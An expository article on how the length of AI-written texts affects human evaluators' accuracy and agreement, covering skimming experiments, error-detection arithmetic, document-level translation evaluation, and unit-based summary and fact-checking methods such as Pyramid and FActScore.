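In Michael Masson's experiments with texts of 400 to 1,000 words, people who read faster lost important and unimportant information about equally, so skimming seemed to be just poorer reading. Duggan and Payne (2009) later thought longer texts would let readers be more selective, so in *Text Skimming* they used *Scientific American* articles of about 3,000 words, divided into 11 pages.

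In their first experiment, 32 students had a little over five minutes for each article and would have had to read 600 words a minute to finish it. Each student skimmed one article in full and read half of the other at normal speed. The students then judged whether statements were consistent with the article. Further experiments compared skimming with reading half of every paragraph, and with reading half of an article laid out like a website. The table gives the students' sensitivity (d′).

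| Skimming compared with | Important ideas | Details | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second half of the article | 1.67 against 1.13 | 0.92 against 0.86 | 1.38 against 1.21 |
| First half of every paragraph | 1.42 against 1.27 | 0.85 against 0.83 | 1.36 against 1.32 |
| Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 against 1.21 | 0.85 against 0.61 | 1.36 against 1.31 |
| Half of a website with few links | 1.19 against 1.22 | 0.67 against 0.76 | 1.06 against 1.19 |
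| Half of a website with more links | 1.44 against 1.05 | 0.65 against 0.89 | 1.09 against 0.96 |

Skimming was reliably better only for important ideas, and only in the first and last comparisons. It had no reliable advantage over reading half of every paragraph, which suggests that skimmers gained mainly by spreading their time over the whole article. On the website with few links, where moving around took more effort, the advantage disappeared.

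Duggan and Payne tracked the students' eyes in the second experiment. Skimmers spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, on paragraphs near the top of a page than on those lower down, and on early pages than on late ones. Nearly all of them went through the pages in order and seldom turned back. In *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), Duggan and Payne reanalysed the same eye movements and concluded that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their test scores. This conclusion is more favourable to skimming than the comparison with half-paragraphs was, but it comes from the same small group of students.

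The results for false statements matter most for a judge. In the first experiment, skimmers accepted 40% of the false statements about details, compared with 32% for students who had read half the article, and they were generally more inclined to answer "true". A judge who skims a source to check a claim may therefore be too ready to think that the source supports it. Some annotators who check summaries have started by skimming the source and ended up reading all of it.

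The students also had little idea where in the article they had read something. Shown a sentence from it, skimmers picked the right page out of 11 only about a quarter of the time and were off by more than two pages on average. Those who had read half the article did no better. So even a reader who suspects that two passages contradict each other may have to search for the other passage.

Skimmers are especially likely to miss cross-passage errors. If a skimmer reads a random half of the passages in a report, she sees half of the local errors. But she sees both sides of only a quarter of the contradictions (½ × ½), and she still has to remember the first side when she reaches the second. If she reads a fifth of the passages, she sees both sides of only 4% of them.

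### Three readers of a 40-page report

Suppose another bus report has 40 pages of 250 words each. A table on page 6 lists lifetime costs of €1.90 a kilometre for an electric bus and €1.70 for a diesel bus. The conclusion on page 38 recommends electric buses "because they cost less over their lifetime".

The first official reads straight through. At 238 words a minute, she reaches page 38 about 33 minutes after leaving page 6. She is certain to have seen both passages, but the table contains only numbers. Unless she worked out on page 6 that diesel was cheaper, she has no memory of a statement that conflicts with the conclusion. If she read praise for the low running costs of electric buses in between, she may also have come to think of electric as cheaper. She can catch the error if she compared the costs when she read the table and the word "lifetime" reminds her of the result. A note in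 the margin of page 6 would improve her chances, and so would reading the conclusion first, because she would then have the claim in mind when she reached the table.

The second official has 17 minutes and skims at 600 words a minute. If she behaves like the students, she'll open most of the pages, favour the early ones, and read the beginnings of paragraphs. She'll probably take in the recommendation, because it's one of the report's main ideas, but she's less likely to remember the costs in the table, because skimmers remember details poorly. (Duggan and Payne tested prose, so applying their finding to tables is a guess.) She'd do best to abandon the page order, find the claim the recommendation depends on, and spend her remaining minutes looking for the figures behind it.

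The third official searches the file for "lifetime" and has both passages on her screen within a minute. She doesn't need to remember anything, so she is the most likely of the three to catch this contradiction, if she thinks to check the cost and the table uses the same word. If the table's heading is "total cost of ownership", her search will miss it. She may also see contradictions that don't exist, for instance if the table leaves out a subsidy that page 20 explains. Ahuja and colleagues ran a program that compared every pair of sentences in a story without the surrounding context, and it flagged all of the flawed stories but also nearly all of the sound ones.

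Searching can also reveal an omission. If the third official searches for "winter" and gets no results, she may have found a gap that the first official could miss in 42 minutes of careful reading. She should also search for "cold" and "temperature" before deciding that the report omits the subject.

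## How accuracy and agreement change with length

An official who corrects every false claim she finds in the bus report is less likely to have caught them all if the report is longer. But a longer report gives her more evidence about what share of the claims was false to begin with, which could help her decide whether the city should use the same AI system again.

### Two questions about the same errors

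Suppose that a report has *n* units, that each is false with probability *e*, and that the reader catches each false one with probability *d*. A given unit is then false and gets past her with probability *e*(1 − *d*). If the units are independent, the chance that none gets past her is (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*, so the chance that at least one error survives her review is

P = 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*

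For a report in which 2% of the claims are false and a reader who catches 70% of them, the formula gives:

| Units | Chance that an error survives | Errors missed on average | Detection rate needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.06 | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.6 | 97% |
| 500 | 95% | 3 | 99.5% |

A little more care is enough for the short text, but for the longer ones the reader would need to catch a far higher share of errors than the proofreaders in the earlier experiments did, even when those errors were misspellings.

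On average, she flags *ed* of the units, or 1.4%, when the true figure is 2%, so her estimate of the share is biased by 0.6 percentage points however long the text is. Her estimate also varies by chance, because one report is only a sample of what the system writes. The standard error is √(*ed*(1 − *ed*)/*n*), which is 3.7 percentage points for 10 units, 1.2 for 100 and 0.5 for 500. Beyond about 380 units, the bias is larger than the standard error. If she read fifty reports of 200 claims each, her 95% confidence interval would run from 1.2% to 1.6%, which excludes the true share.

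False alarms can hide the bias. If the evaluator also wrongly flags 0.6% of the true claims, she will report an error rate of almost exactly 2%. But three in ten of her flags will be wrong, and she will still miss as many errors as before.

Judges who are asked only whether a text contains an error can agree perfectly on long texts without having found any of the same errors. If 2% of units contain an error, 18% of 10-unit texts contain at least one, and so do practically all 500-unit texts. *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) reports a case in which professional translators agreed that every document in one machine-translated set contained at least one error. Observed agreement and chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero).

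### When the units are not independent

The formula's result depends almost entirely on the average detection rate, so fatigue matters little unless it changes that average. A reader whose detection rate falls steadily from 80% to 60% misses about as many errors as one who stays at 70%. Length does extra harm if it lowers the average. If a reader catches 70% of errors in a 100-unit text but only 60% in a 500-unit text, the chance that an error survives in the longer text is 98%, compared with 95% at the higher detection rate. She also reports 1.2% of its units as wrong instead of 1.4%, so the underestimate grows with length. Learning can raise the detection rate, since a reader who discovers that a report confuses miles with kilometres will check the remaining distances.

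Errors also come in groups. Suppose that the 500 units form 100 blocks of five, that all five claims in a block rest on the same figure, and that a reader who notices one bad claim notices the other four. The chance that she misses at least one error falls from 95% to 45%, because she has 100 separate chances to miss something instead of 500. She still misses three errors on average, but now she misses them five at a time. The standard error of her estimate of the share also rises from 0.5 to 1.2 points, because the 500 units are no longer independent.

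The error rate also differs between reports. If half of a system's reports have no errors and the other half have 4% of their claims wrong, the average error rate is still 2%, but only about half of the 500-unit reports contain an error.

Contradictions per claim increase with length because the number of pairs of claims grows faster than the number of claims. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, a report with 100 claims contains 0.5 contradictions on average, and a report with 500 claims contains about 12. The formula assumes that the error rate per unit is the same at every length, so it doesn't fit contradictions.

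### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Machine translation researchers have compared human ratings of short and long passages more directly than researchers in most other fields. They used to have people rate single sentences in random order, which is cheap. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues used such ratings to argue that a system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did.

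Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the claim of human parity on the same translations. Professional translators chose between the human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole articles, which averaged eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese source and judged which version expressed its meaning better (adequacy). Others saw only the English and judged which was better written (fluency).

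| Judged for | Unit | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred machine | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 41% | 9% | 50% | 0.14 |
| Adequacy | Document | 52% | 11% | 37% | 0.13 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 51% | 17% | 32% | 0.13 |
| Fluency | Document | 50% | 29% | 22% | 0.32 |

When judging adequacy, the translators had no statistically significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of the sentences has little reason to object to the name in it.

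The verdict on adequacy changed but agreement did not, so kappa would not have shown that judging by the sentence concealed anything. The low agreement was not due to carelessness. Läubli and colleagues had scrambled the words in some of the translations as a check, and the translators rejected all but 6 of 168. They differed in how they used ties. One judge of adequacy never declared a tie between documents, and another did so for 15 of 50. The experiment has no independent reference answer, since Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better. It also tested only short articles and a system that translated each sentence separately.

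Evaluators can miss some translation errors when they see a sentence without its context. If the narrator of an English novel is a woman and says "I was tired", a Portuguese translation should use the feminine *cansada*, but the masculine *cansado* also looks right when the sentence is read alone. *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) cites an earlier survey of 300 sentences in which more than a third needed context beyond the sentence itself to be translated or judged. Of those, 23% needed more than the two preceding sentences.

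### How much to show and how much to score

Judging "by the document" can mean showing the judge more text or asking her for one score that covers more text. Castilho's second study separates the two. Eight professional translators judged Google Translate's Brazilian Portuguese translations of 14 short English documents (513 sentences in total), including news, talks, product reviews and excerpts from novels. They scored some sentences in isolation and others with the whole document in view, and then gave each document they had seen a single score. They also compared Google's translations with DeepL's. The table gives their agreement, measured by a form of kappa for more than two judges.

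| Judgment | Set of texts | Isolated sentence | Sentence with document in view | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 1 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Fluency | 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Better translation | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Better translation | 2 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Showing the document made little difference to agreement, except on fluency in the first set. Asking for a single score lowered agreement every time. The figures in the last column are uncertain because they come from 14 documents divided between two sets. They also count a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement. When Castilho gave partial credit for near misses, agreement on adequacy in the first set was 0.40, 0.41 and 0.30, a much smaller drop.

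The translators' accounts are consistent with this. In Castilho's first study, five translators gave one score to each document. On a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring), they rated this task 1.8, compared with 3.2 for scoring isolated sentences. They also found errors harder to spot in full texts. In the second study, they scored each sentence with the text in view and rated the task 4.6, compared with 3.75 for isolated sentences. They also found errors easier to spot this way. They had about half as many sentences to judge in the second study, which may partly explain why they found the work less tiring.

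### Agreement at different lengths

*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) reports how agreement changes with document length. Grundkiewicz and colleagues analysed ratings from WMT, a yearly conference that has large numbers of people score translated news from 0 to 100. In 2019 the judges saw one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and then scored the whole document. In 2020 they saw the whole document on one scrolling screen from the start. Grundkiewicz and colleagues counted two scores as agreeing if they were within 15 points of each other, and calculated kappa for documents of different lengths in the four languages that both years covered.

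| Segments in document | 2019, whole-document score | 2019, average of segment scores | 2020, whole-document score | 2020, average of segment scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 6–10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 11–15 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 16–20 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 21–25 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| More than 25 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

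In 2020, agreement on whole-document scores halved between the shortest documents and the longest, but in 2019 it hardly changed after the first few segments, so length alone does not explain the fall. Each row also covers different documents, and a long news story may be harder to translate or judge for reasons unrelated to its length.

Averages of segment scores agree better than whole-document scores in every row, but part of the difference comes from averaging itself. The chance correction assumes that a guessing judge picks evenly from the whole scale, so two guesses land within 15 points of each other 29% of the time. If two judges instead gave every segment a random score with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, their scores for one segment would agree 40% of the time, but their averages over 25 segments would agree 99% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.99. Measured agreement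 did not rise with length in this way, perhaps because a harsh judge is harsh on every segment and averaging does not remove that bias.

Judges took longer when they could see the whole document. A batch of 200 segments took 111 minutes in 2020, when they could, compared with 66 in 2019, when they could not. The increase was 37% for documents of up to about ten segments and 74% for those of about twenty or more. Judges with the full document also sped up, from 86 seconds on the first three segments to 51 on the last three. Grundkiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges read ahead and then drew on what they had read, but the times would look much the same if the judges had become less careful.

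Judges rarely used context to revise their scores. In 2020 they could correct any segment score before finishing a document, but they did so for only 1.9% of segments. They then spent about six seconds scoring the whole document. Across all languages, that score had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of their segment scores, so it added little information. It correlated slightly more with the last five segments (0.90) than with the first five (0.86), so a whole-output rating may give extra weight to whatever the judge read last.

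### What averaging hides

Agreement also depends on whether one compares verdicts on single outputs or average scores for systems. Suppose that the true quality of several systems varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and that a judge's score for one output strays from its system's quality by 20 points. If two judges stray independently and each scores *m* outputs per system, their averages have an expected correlation of

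25 / (25 + 400/*m*)

The correlation between two judges is 0.06 with one output per system, 0.79 with 60, and 0.94 with 240. Two judges can therefore rank systems similarly while barely agreeing on any particular report. Averaging over more outputs does not correct for errors that both judges overlook.

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), three people looked for errors in 240 texts that four AI systems had written from data such as weather records and phone specifications. Their agreement was strong both for single texts and for systems, but it depended heavily on the type of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.81 for incorrect facts and much lower for claims that were misleading or impossible to check against the data. A high overall figure can therefore hide a type of error for which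 the judges have no common standard.

The study does not isolate the effect of length, but it illustrates why length is a poor measure of difficulty. Systems made the most errors when writing weather forecasts, although the data for chart captions were longer on average. A caption described a single series of values, while a forecast had to condense many kinds of measurement. The unit being judged may also matter for book summaries, which people can score whole or clause by clause, and for novels, where two readers may agree about the plot but disagree about the book as a whole.

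### Why there are few length curves

A clean experiment would put the same passages, with the same errors, into texts of different lengths and give them to comparable readers. Glenberg's experiment came close by showing the same paragraphs with and without an introduction, but even the longer version was only three paragraphs. Castilho kept the sentences the same and varied the context, with different translators in each condition. Läubli and colleagues drew different sentences and articles from the same pool of news.

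Scaling such an experiment up to reports takes a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 70% from one of 60%, a researcher needs about 360 errors at each length. If 2% of claims are false, each length requires 18,000 claims. At one claim per 50 words, as in the bus report, that is 900,000 words, which take 63 hours to read. Establishing the reference answer at three minutes a claim takes another 900 hours. The researcher could plant more errors to save time, but readers might behave differently when errors are common.

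No one can plot agreement against length from published studies either, judging by a survey by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They started from 9,172 papers presented at the main language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used language models to pick out 1,891 in which people evaluated long or medium-length AI text. They then read 284 such papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and answered 37 questions about each. None of the questions asks how long the outputs were or how long the judges spent reading, so the survey cannot relate agreement to length.

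Mei and colleagues chose these tasks partly because they are burdensome for people to judge (they cite Xu and colleagues' 2023 work on long-form question answering). They also checked whether each paper gave any information on 20 points needed to repeat its evaluation. The median number covered was 7, though they had expected most papers to cover 15 or 16.

| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
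|---|---|
| What the judges evaluated | 98% |
| Number of outputs or other items judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Instructions to the judges | about 50% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Standard errors or similar statistics | 9% |

Among papers that reported these numbers, the median evaluation covered 170 items, and the most common number of judges was three. No paper calculated in advance how many items it needed. An evaluation of that size can separate a good system from a poor one, but 170 claims with a 2% error rate contain only three or four errors, far too few to measure how often judges miss them.

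These figures also depend on people's reading of long documents. After three weeks of training, the three junior readers agreed with the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The team had planned to cover more papers but cut back because the task was so hard.

The share of long-form papers that use human evaluation has fallen. According to counts by Mei and colleagues, it was 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers that used human evaluation rose from 446 to 872, but research on long-form text grew even faster. The counts are rough, since a fifth of the papers that the language models had selected for reading turned out not to qualify.

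Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full also used language models as judges. Researchers increasingly use people to check those automated judges, but the trend is uneven. At EMNLP, one of the largest conferences they covered, the share of papers in which people and models judged the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. The team saw no obvious improvement in how such papers reported their human evaluations.

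## Splitting a text into small units to judge

The translators in Castilho's study agreed with each other more when they scored single sentences than when they gave a whole document one score. People who evaluate summaries had started splitting texts years earlier, because good summaries of the same text can differ in content. For example, two officials who summarise the same bus report will choose different content, and an AI system's summary may differ from both, yet all three may be good.

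The *Pyramid method*, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses this variation to weight each piece of information. Suppose four officials each summarise the bus report. An expert identifies every *content unit* in their summaries and weights it by the number of summaries that contain it. A content unit is a single piece of information, however it is worded.

| Content unit | Weight |
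|---|---|
| The city should buy electric buses | 4 |
| Electric buses cost more to buy | 3 |
| Electric buses cost less to run | 3 |
| The depots need chargers | 2 |
| Deliveries could start in spring | 1 |

For a summary that expresses *n* of these units,

score = total weight of its units / largest total weight of any *n* units

An AI summary that contains the recommendation, the chargers and the delivery date totals 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The best total for three units is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the summary scores 7/10. A summary with the recommendation and either the purchase cost or the running cost scores 7/7. *The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, calls the weights empirical because they come from what people chose to include, not from one assessor's opinion. The formula also gives full marks (4/4) to a summary that contains only the recommendation, so it works best when all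 summaries have the same length.

### Cheaper and finer units

Pyramid scoring takes a lot of expert time. For two evaluations in 2005 and 2006, experts extracted an average of 105 units per topic from four 250-word summaries, and annotators then looked for each unit in every system's summary. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) used crowd workers instead. Two workers each wrote eight short statements from every reference summary. The researchers removed duplicates, which left about 51 statements per topic, and sampled 32 of them. Five workers then judged whether each sampled statement followed from the system's summary. Nobody had to merge matching statements from different references, because a fact that all four references mention is more likely to enter the sample, perhaps several times.

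The resulting system scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the expert Pyramid scores on the 2005 data and 0.74 on the 2006 data. When experts gave each summary one overall score, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.60. Shapira and colleagues repeated the judging for eight systems, and scores changed by 10% on average, compared with 24% in an earlier experiment in which crowd workers gave overall scores. Evaluating a system on 20 topics cost $108. Using three workers instead of five lowered the correlations by 6 to 8 points. For some topics, the 32 statements missed important information, which unfairly lowered the systems' scores.

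Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, wrote shorter units, called atomic content units, from a single reference summary of each text and weighted them equally. Crowd workers only had to say whether a system's summary contained each unit. On a set of news articles, the same pool of workers also rated whole summaries from 1 to 5 in three ways. The table gives the workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for more than two judges), and the correlation between 12 systems' scores and the average length of their summaries.

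| What the workers judged | Agreement | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked the summary, without seeing the article | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| How well it covered the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| How well it matched the reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Whether it contained each unit (score adjusted for length) | 0.75 | −0.30 |

Coverage ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from workers who had not seen the article. Workers rating coverage were apparently reporting mostly how much they liked the summary, and they liked long summaries.

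The high agreement on units is partly due to the question, since "Does this text contain this fact?" is easier to answer than "How good is this text?". The researchers also wrote all the units themselves, so the figure doesn't reflect how differently two people might split a text. Another limitation is that the unit score depends on the reference. In a further comparison of four systems, workers rated GPT-3's summaries best for coverage and the human reference summaries worst, yet GPT-3's summaries contained the smallest share of the reference units (27%). Either the workers were swayed by style or the references were poor summaries, and agreement on units doesn't show which.

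Even a short unit can be partly right. If a reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine and the system's summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, the unit "British firm developed the vaccine" gets no credit. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits such units further by having crowd workers write question-and-answer pairs for each verb, such as who developed something and what they developed. This gave 17 units per reference, compared with 11 with Liu's method. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of a verb's pairs, so partial credit made a difference. Agreement was 0.74, about the same as with the larger units. A rule based on verbs does not cover headlines without one, such as one that put Lewis Hamilton "over half-a-second clear" of his team-mate, and the researchers had to write those pairs by hand.

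All these scores measure recall, so a system could get a perfect score by copying the whole article. Both teams therefore penalise summaries that are longer than the reference. If a summary is *L* times as long as its reference and *L* is greater than 1, they multiply its score by e^((1 − *L*)/α), where a larger α makes the penalty milder. Zhang and colleagues set α to 6, so a summary twice as long as its reference loses 15% of its score.

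### Checking faithfulness clause by clause

Comparing a system's summary with units from a reference summary can show that the system left out a recommendation, but not that it invented a subsidy. To measure *faithfulness* (whether what a summary says is stated in, or follows from, its source), an annotator has to split the system's own summary into units and check each one against the source.

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested systems on summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 101, nobody evaluated any summaries by hand, and in another 17, people evaluated only short ones. Of the remaining 44, 37 collected judgments of whole summaries and 6 of smaller parts. Only 12 reported inter-annotator agreement, and only 2 released their raw annotations.

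Krishna and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, which averaged just over 200 words. Some summarized science fiction stories of about 5,200 words from the SQuALITY collection, and the others summarized biomedical articles of about 3,100 words from PubMed. (A later passage of the paper swaps these two lengths.) Three annotators rated each whole summary for faithfulness, on a 100-point scale for the stories and a 5-point scale for the articles. The researchers also cut the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses, and three annotators marked each clause as faithful or not. Each annotator's score for a summary was the percentage of its clauses they marked as faithful. The table shows the average standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

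| Summaries | Rated whole | Judged by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The gain was large for the stories and smaller for the articles. It was smallest where the researchers had stopped the systems from copying six words in a row, perhaps because annotators can confirm a clause more easily when the source has the same wording. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

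As with the translation scores, averaging accounts for some of the gain. Krishna estimates that a 24-word summary has two or three clauses, so a 227-word SQuALITY summary has about 24. If annotators never looked at the source and passed each clause with a probability of 80%, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/24), or about 8 points, which is close to the measured spreads. A small spread in the totals therefore does not show that the annotators agreed about which clauses were false.

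### Judging half the clauses

To test whether annotators could judge fewer clauses, Krishna and colleagues drew random samples of the clause judgments they had already collected. Ranking the summaries on half the clauses gave a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking based on all the clauses. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 89% to 95% of pairs in the same order. But the full scores include the sampled judgments, so some of this correlation is automatic, and any annotator mistakes in the sample affect both scores.

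When annotators judged only half the clauses, the spread between their scores rose by 30 to 40%. This is about what chance would produce, since halving the number of independent verdicts would raise the spread by 41% (a factor of √2). With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the PubMed scores varied more between annotators than the whole-summary ratings did. The researchers found that giving each annotator a different sample of clauses worked better than giving everyone the same ones.

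Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may fail for summaries with very few errors. If one of a summary's 24 clauses is false, an annotator who reads 12 at random has a 50% chance of not reading it.

### Highlighting the source

Annotators also have to find the right passage in the source, and earlier researchers had recommended highlighting it for them. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 100 human-written story summaries. They planted an error in half of the summaries, such as a wrong name or an added "not", and adjusted the rest of each summary to fit. Some annotators saw no highlights, while others saw highlights chosen either by SuperPAL, the best of the eight programs the researchers had tried, or by the researchers themselves.

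| Highlights | Accuracy | Kappa | Median seconds per clause | Median seconds, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Even perfect highlights did not make annotators more accurate. They sped up work on the first few clauses, but annotators soon knew the story well enough not to need them. SuperPAL placed the right sentence among its first three choices only 61% of the time. In a questionnaire, five annotators said that highlights helped most when a summary was mostly correct or nearly copied from its source. If a clause was false, there was often no passage to highlight, and annotators had to search the document before they could reject the clause.

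This is the study's only direct test of accuracy. Half the clauses were true and half were false, and the annotators judged 93% correctly. If all seven mistakes per hundred clauses were missed errors, their recall was 86%. That is good, but recall could be lower on real summaries, because half of these clauses were false and the errors were simple kinds. The researchers also did not ask anyone to rate these summaries as a whole. The experiment therefore shows that people can judge clauses accurately, but not that they are more accurate than people who rate whole summaries.

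The method is also slow. Judging a SQuALITY summary takes about 16 minutes at 41 seconds per clause. At the same rate, a 10,000-word report with a clause every ten words would take more than 11 hours.

### What a unit needs to stand alone

Suppose the official's colleague receives a single line from the bus report: "It falls to 200 kilometres in those conditions." He cannot judge it without knowing what falls, for which bus and in what conditions. A unit judged on its own has to name the people and things involved and, where they matter, the time and place. Researchers call rewriting a unit this way *decontextualisation*. Liu's and Zhang's teams avoided much of the problem by showing workers the reference summary next to each unit.

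The need for such rewriting grew with *FActScore* (2023), which extended unit-by-unit judgment to texts without a single source document. Its score is the share of a text's "atomic facts" that a chosen body of knowledge supports, such as Wikipedia for biographies. Checking by hand was slow and expensive, so the researchers also built an automatic version. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, every fact matters equally, and the sources do not conflict. The last assumption fails for the bus report if two manufacturers publish different battery lives. The score also measures only precision, so a system can raise it by writing fewer facts.

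*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit because they lose the context readers need to interpret them. It proposes that each claim include only enough context to stand alone. If an editor turns "it falls to 200 kilometres" into "the range of the €500,000 bus falls to 200 kilometres in winter", a wrong price makes the claim false even if the range is right. If the editor adds the same wrong price to ten claims, the report loses ten marks for one error.

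Finer splitting can also raise a score without any change in the text. If a program extracts 100 more claims as trivial as "a bus is a vehicle", the bus report's score rises from 180/200 (90%) to 280/300 (93%). *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirmed that the choice of splitting method affects the measured support for a text. Comparisons between systems are therefore fair only if the evaluator splits all the texts the same way, and even then the method may overrate a system that writes long, detailed sentences.

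Programs now do most of the splitting, and simple mistakes are becoming rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer and three were missing, but 13 were not self-contained. The researchers were checking their own team's method, and they checked it on answers averaging 27 claims each, not on long reports.

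Recent methods try to find the right unit size instead of always using the smallest units. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), a program learns to decide whether to split each claim further. *TriQua* (2026) keeps a simple fact together with its qualifiers, so "in winter" could stay attached to "the range is 200 kilometres".

### Trivial and fatal errors

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a score that weights all claims equally detects a fatal error. GPT-4o, an AI model, wrote paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions, then removed or falsified the most important piece of information in each answer. For example, an answer about Geronimo's tribe opened with "Sioux" instead of "Apache". GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important. The table gives the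 results for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims: share supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims: share supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital facts from the sources: share the answer contains | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

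When all claims were scored equally, a false answer to the question lowered the score by only six points, and a missing answer didn't lower it at all. Counting only vital claims made a falsehood much easier to detect. Detecting an omission required a separate list of facts that the answer should contain. The measure in the last row seems to detect fatal errors well, but it also flagged 45% of the unaltered answers, some of which may have been wrong to begin with. For open-ended requests, such as a biography, GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and weighting made less difference.

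A weighted score for a text whose claims have weights *w* is

score = total *w* of the true claims / total *w* of all claims

Suppose the battery life is the only false claim among the bus report's 200. If all claims have equal weight, the report scores 99.5%. If the battery life has a weight of 50 and every other claim has a weight of 1, the report scores 199/249, or 80%. But Wanner and colleagues leave open how to choose these weights.

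The Pyramid method weights each fact by how many reference texts mention it, which avoids relying on one person's opinion. *MAD-Fact* (2025) does this with reference answers from several AI models. But the facts that writers mention most often may not be the ones that would do the most harm if they were wrong. For example, only one of four officials might mention that the local grid cannot power the depot, even though that could make the plan unworkable. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, then combines the two ratings. Krishna and colleagues doubt that any single notion of importance will suit every field, since importance also depends on what the reader wants. For the bus report, the official could set the weights herself before she sees the output, so that a fluent passage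 does not influence them.

### What has no unit

Evaluators can score omissions, such as the missing passage about winter, separately by checking a text against a list of required facts. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses such a list and reports three percentages for a summary: the share of sentences without factual errors, the share of listed facts that the summary includes, and the share of sentences that relate to any listed fact. These are 33%, 75% and 66% in its example of a three-sentence travel summary. The separate percentages help a developer distinguish factual errors from omissions and padding. Language models do the checking, but people can write the list. The list reveals the gap about winter only if its writer included that subject. Researchers have also listed the claims in summaries of whole novels and given these lists to people who have read the book.

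No unit captures coherence or emphasis either. Shuffling a summary's clauses at random would not change its faithfulness score, as long as each clause could still stand alone. The two summaries that scored 7/7 in the Pyramid example both contain the recommendation and one true statement about cost, but one says that electric buses cost more to buy and the other says that they cost less to run. They would leave a council with opposite impressions. Judging units separately can also miss contradictions, since the two daily distances in the bus report might each match a different source.

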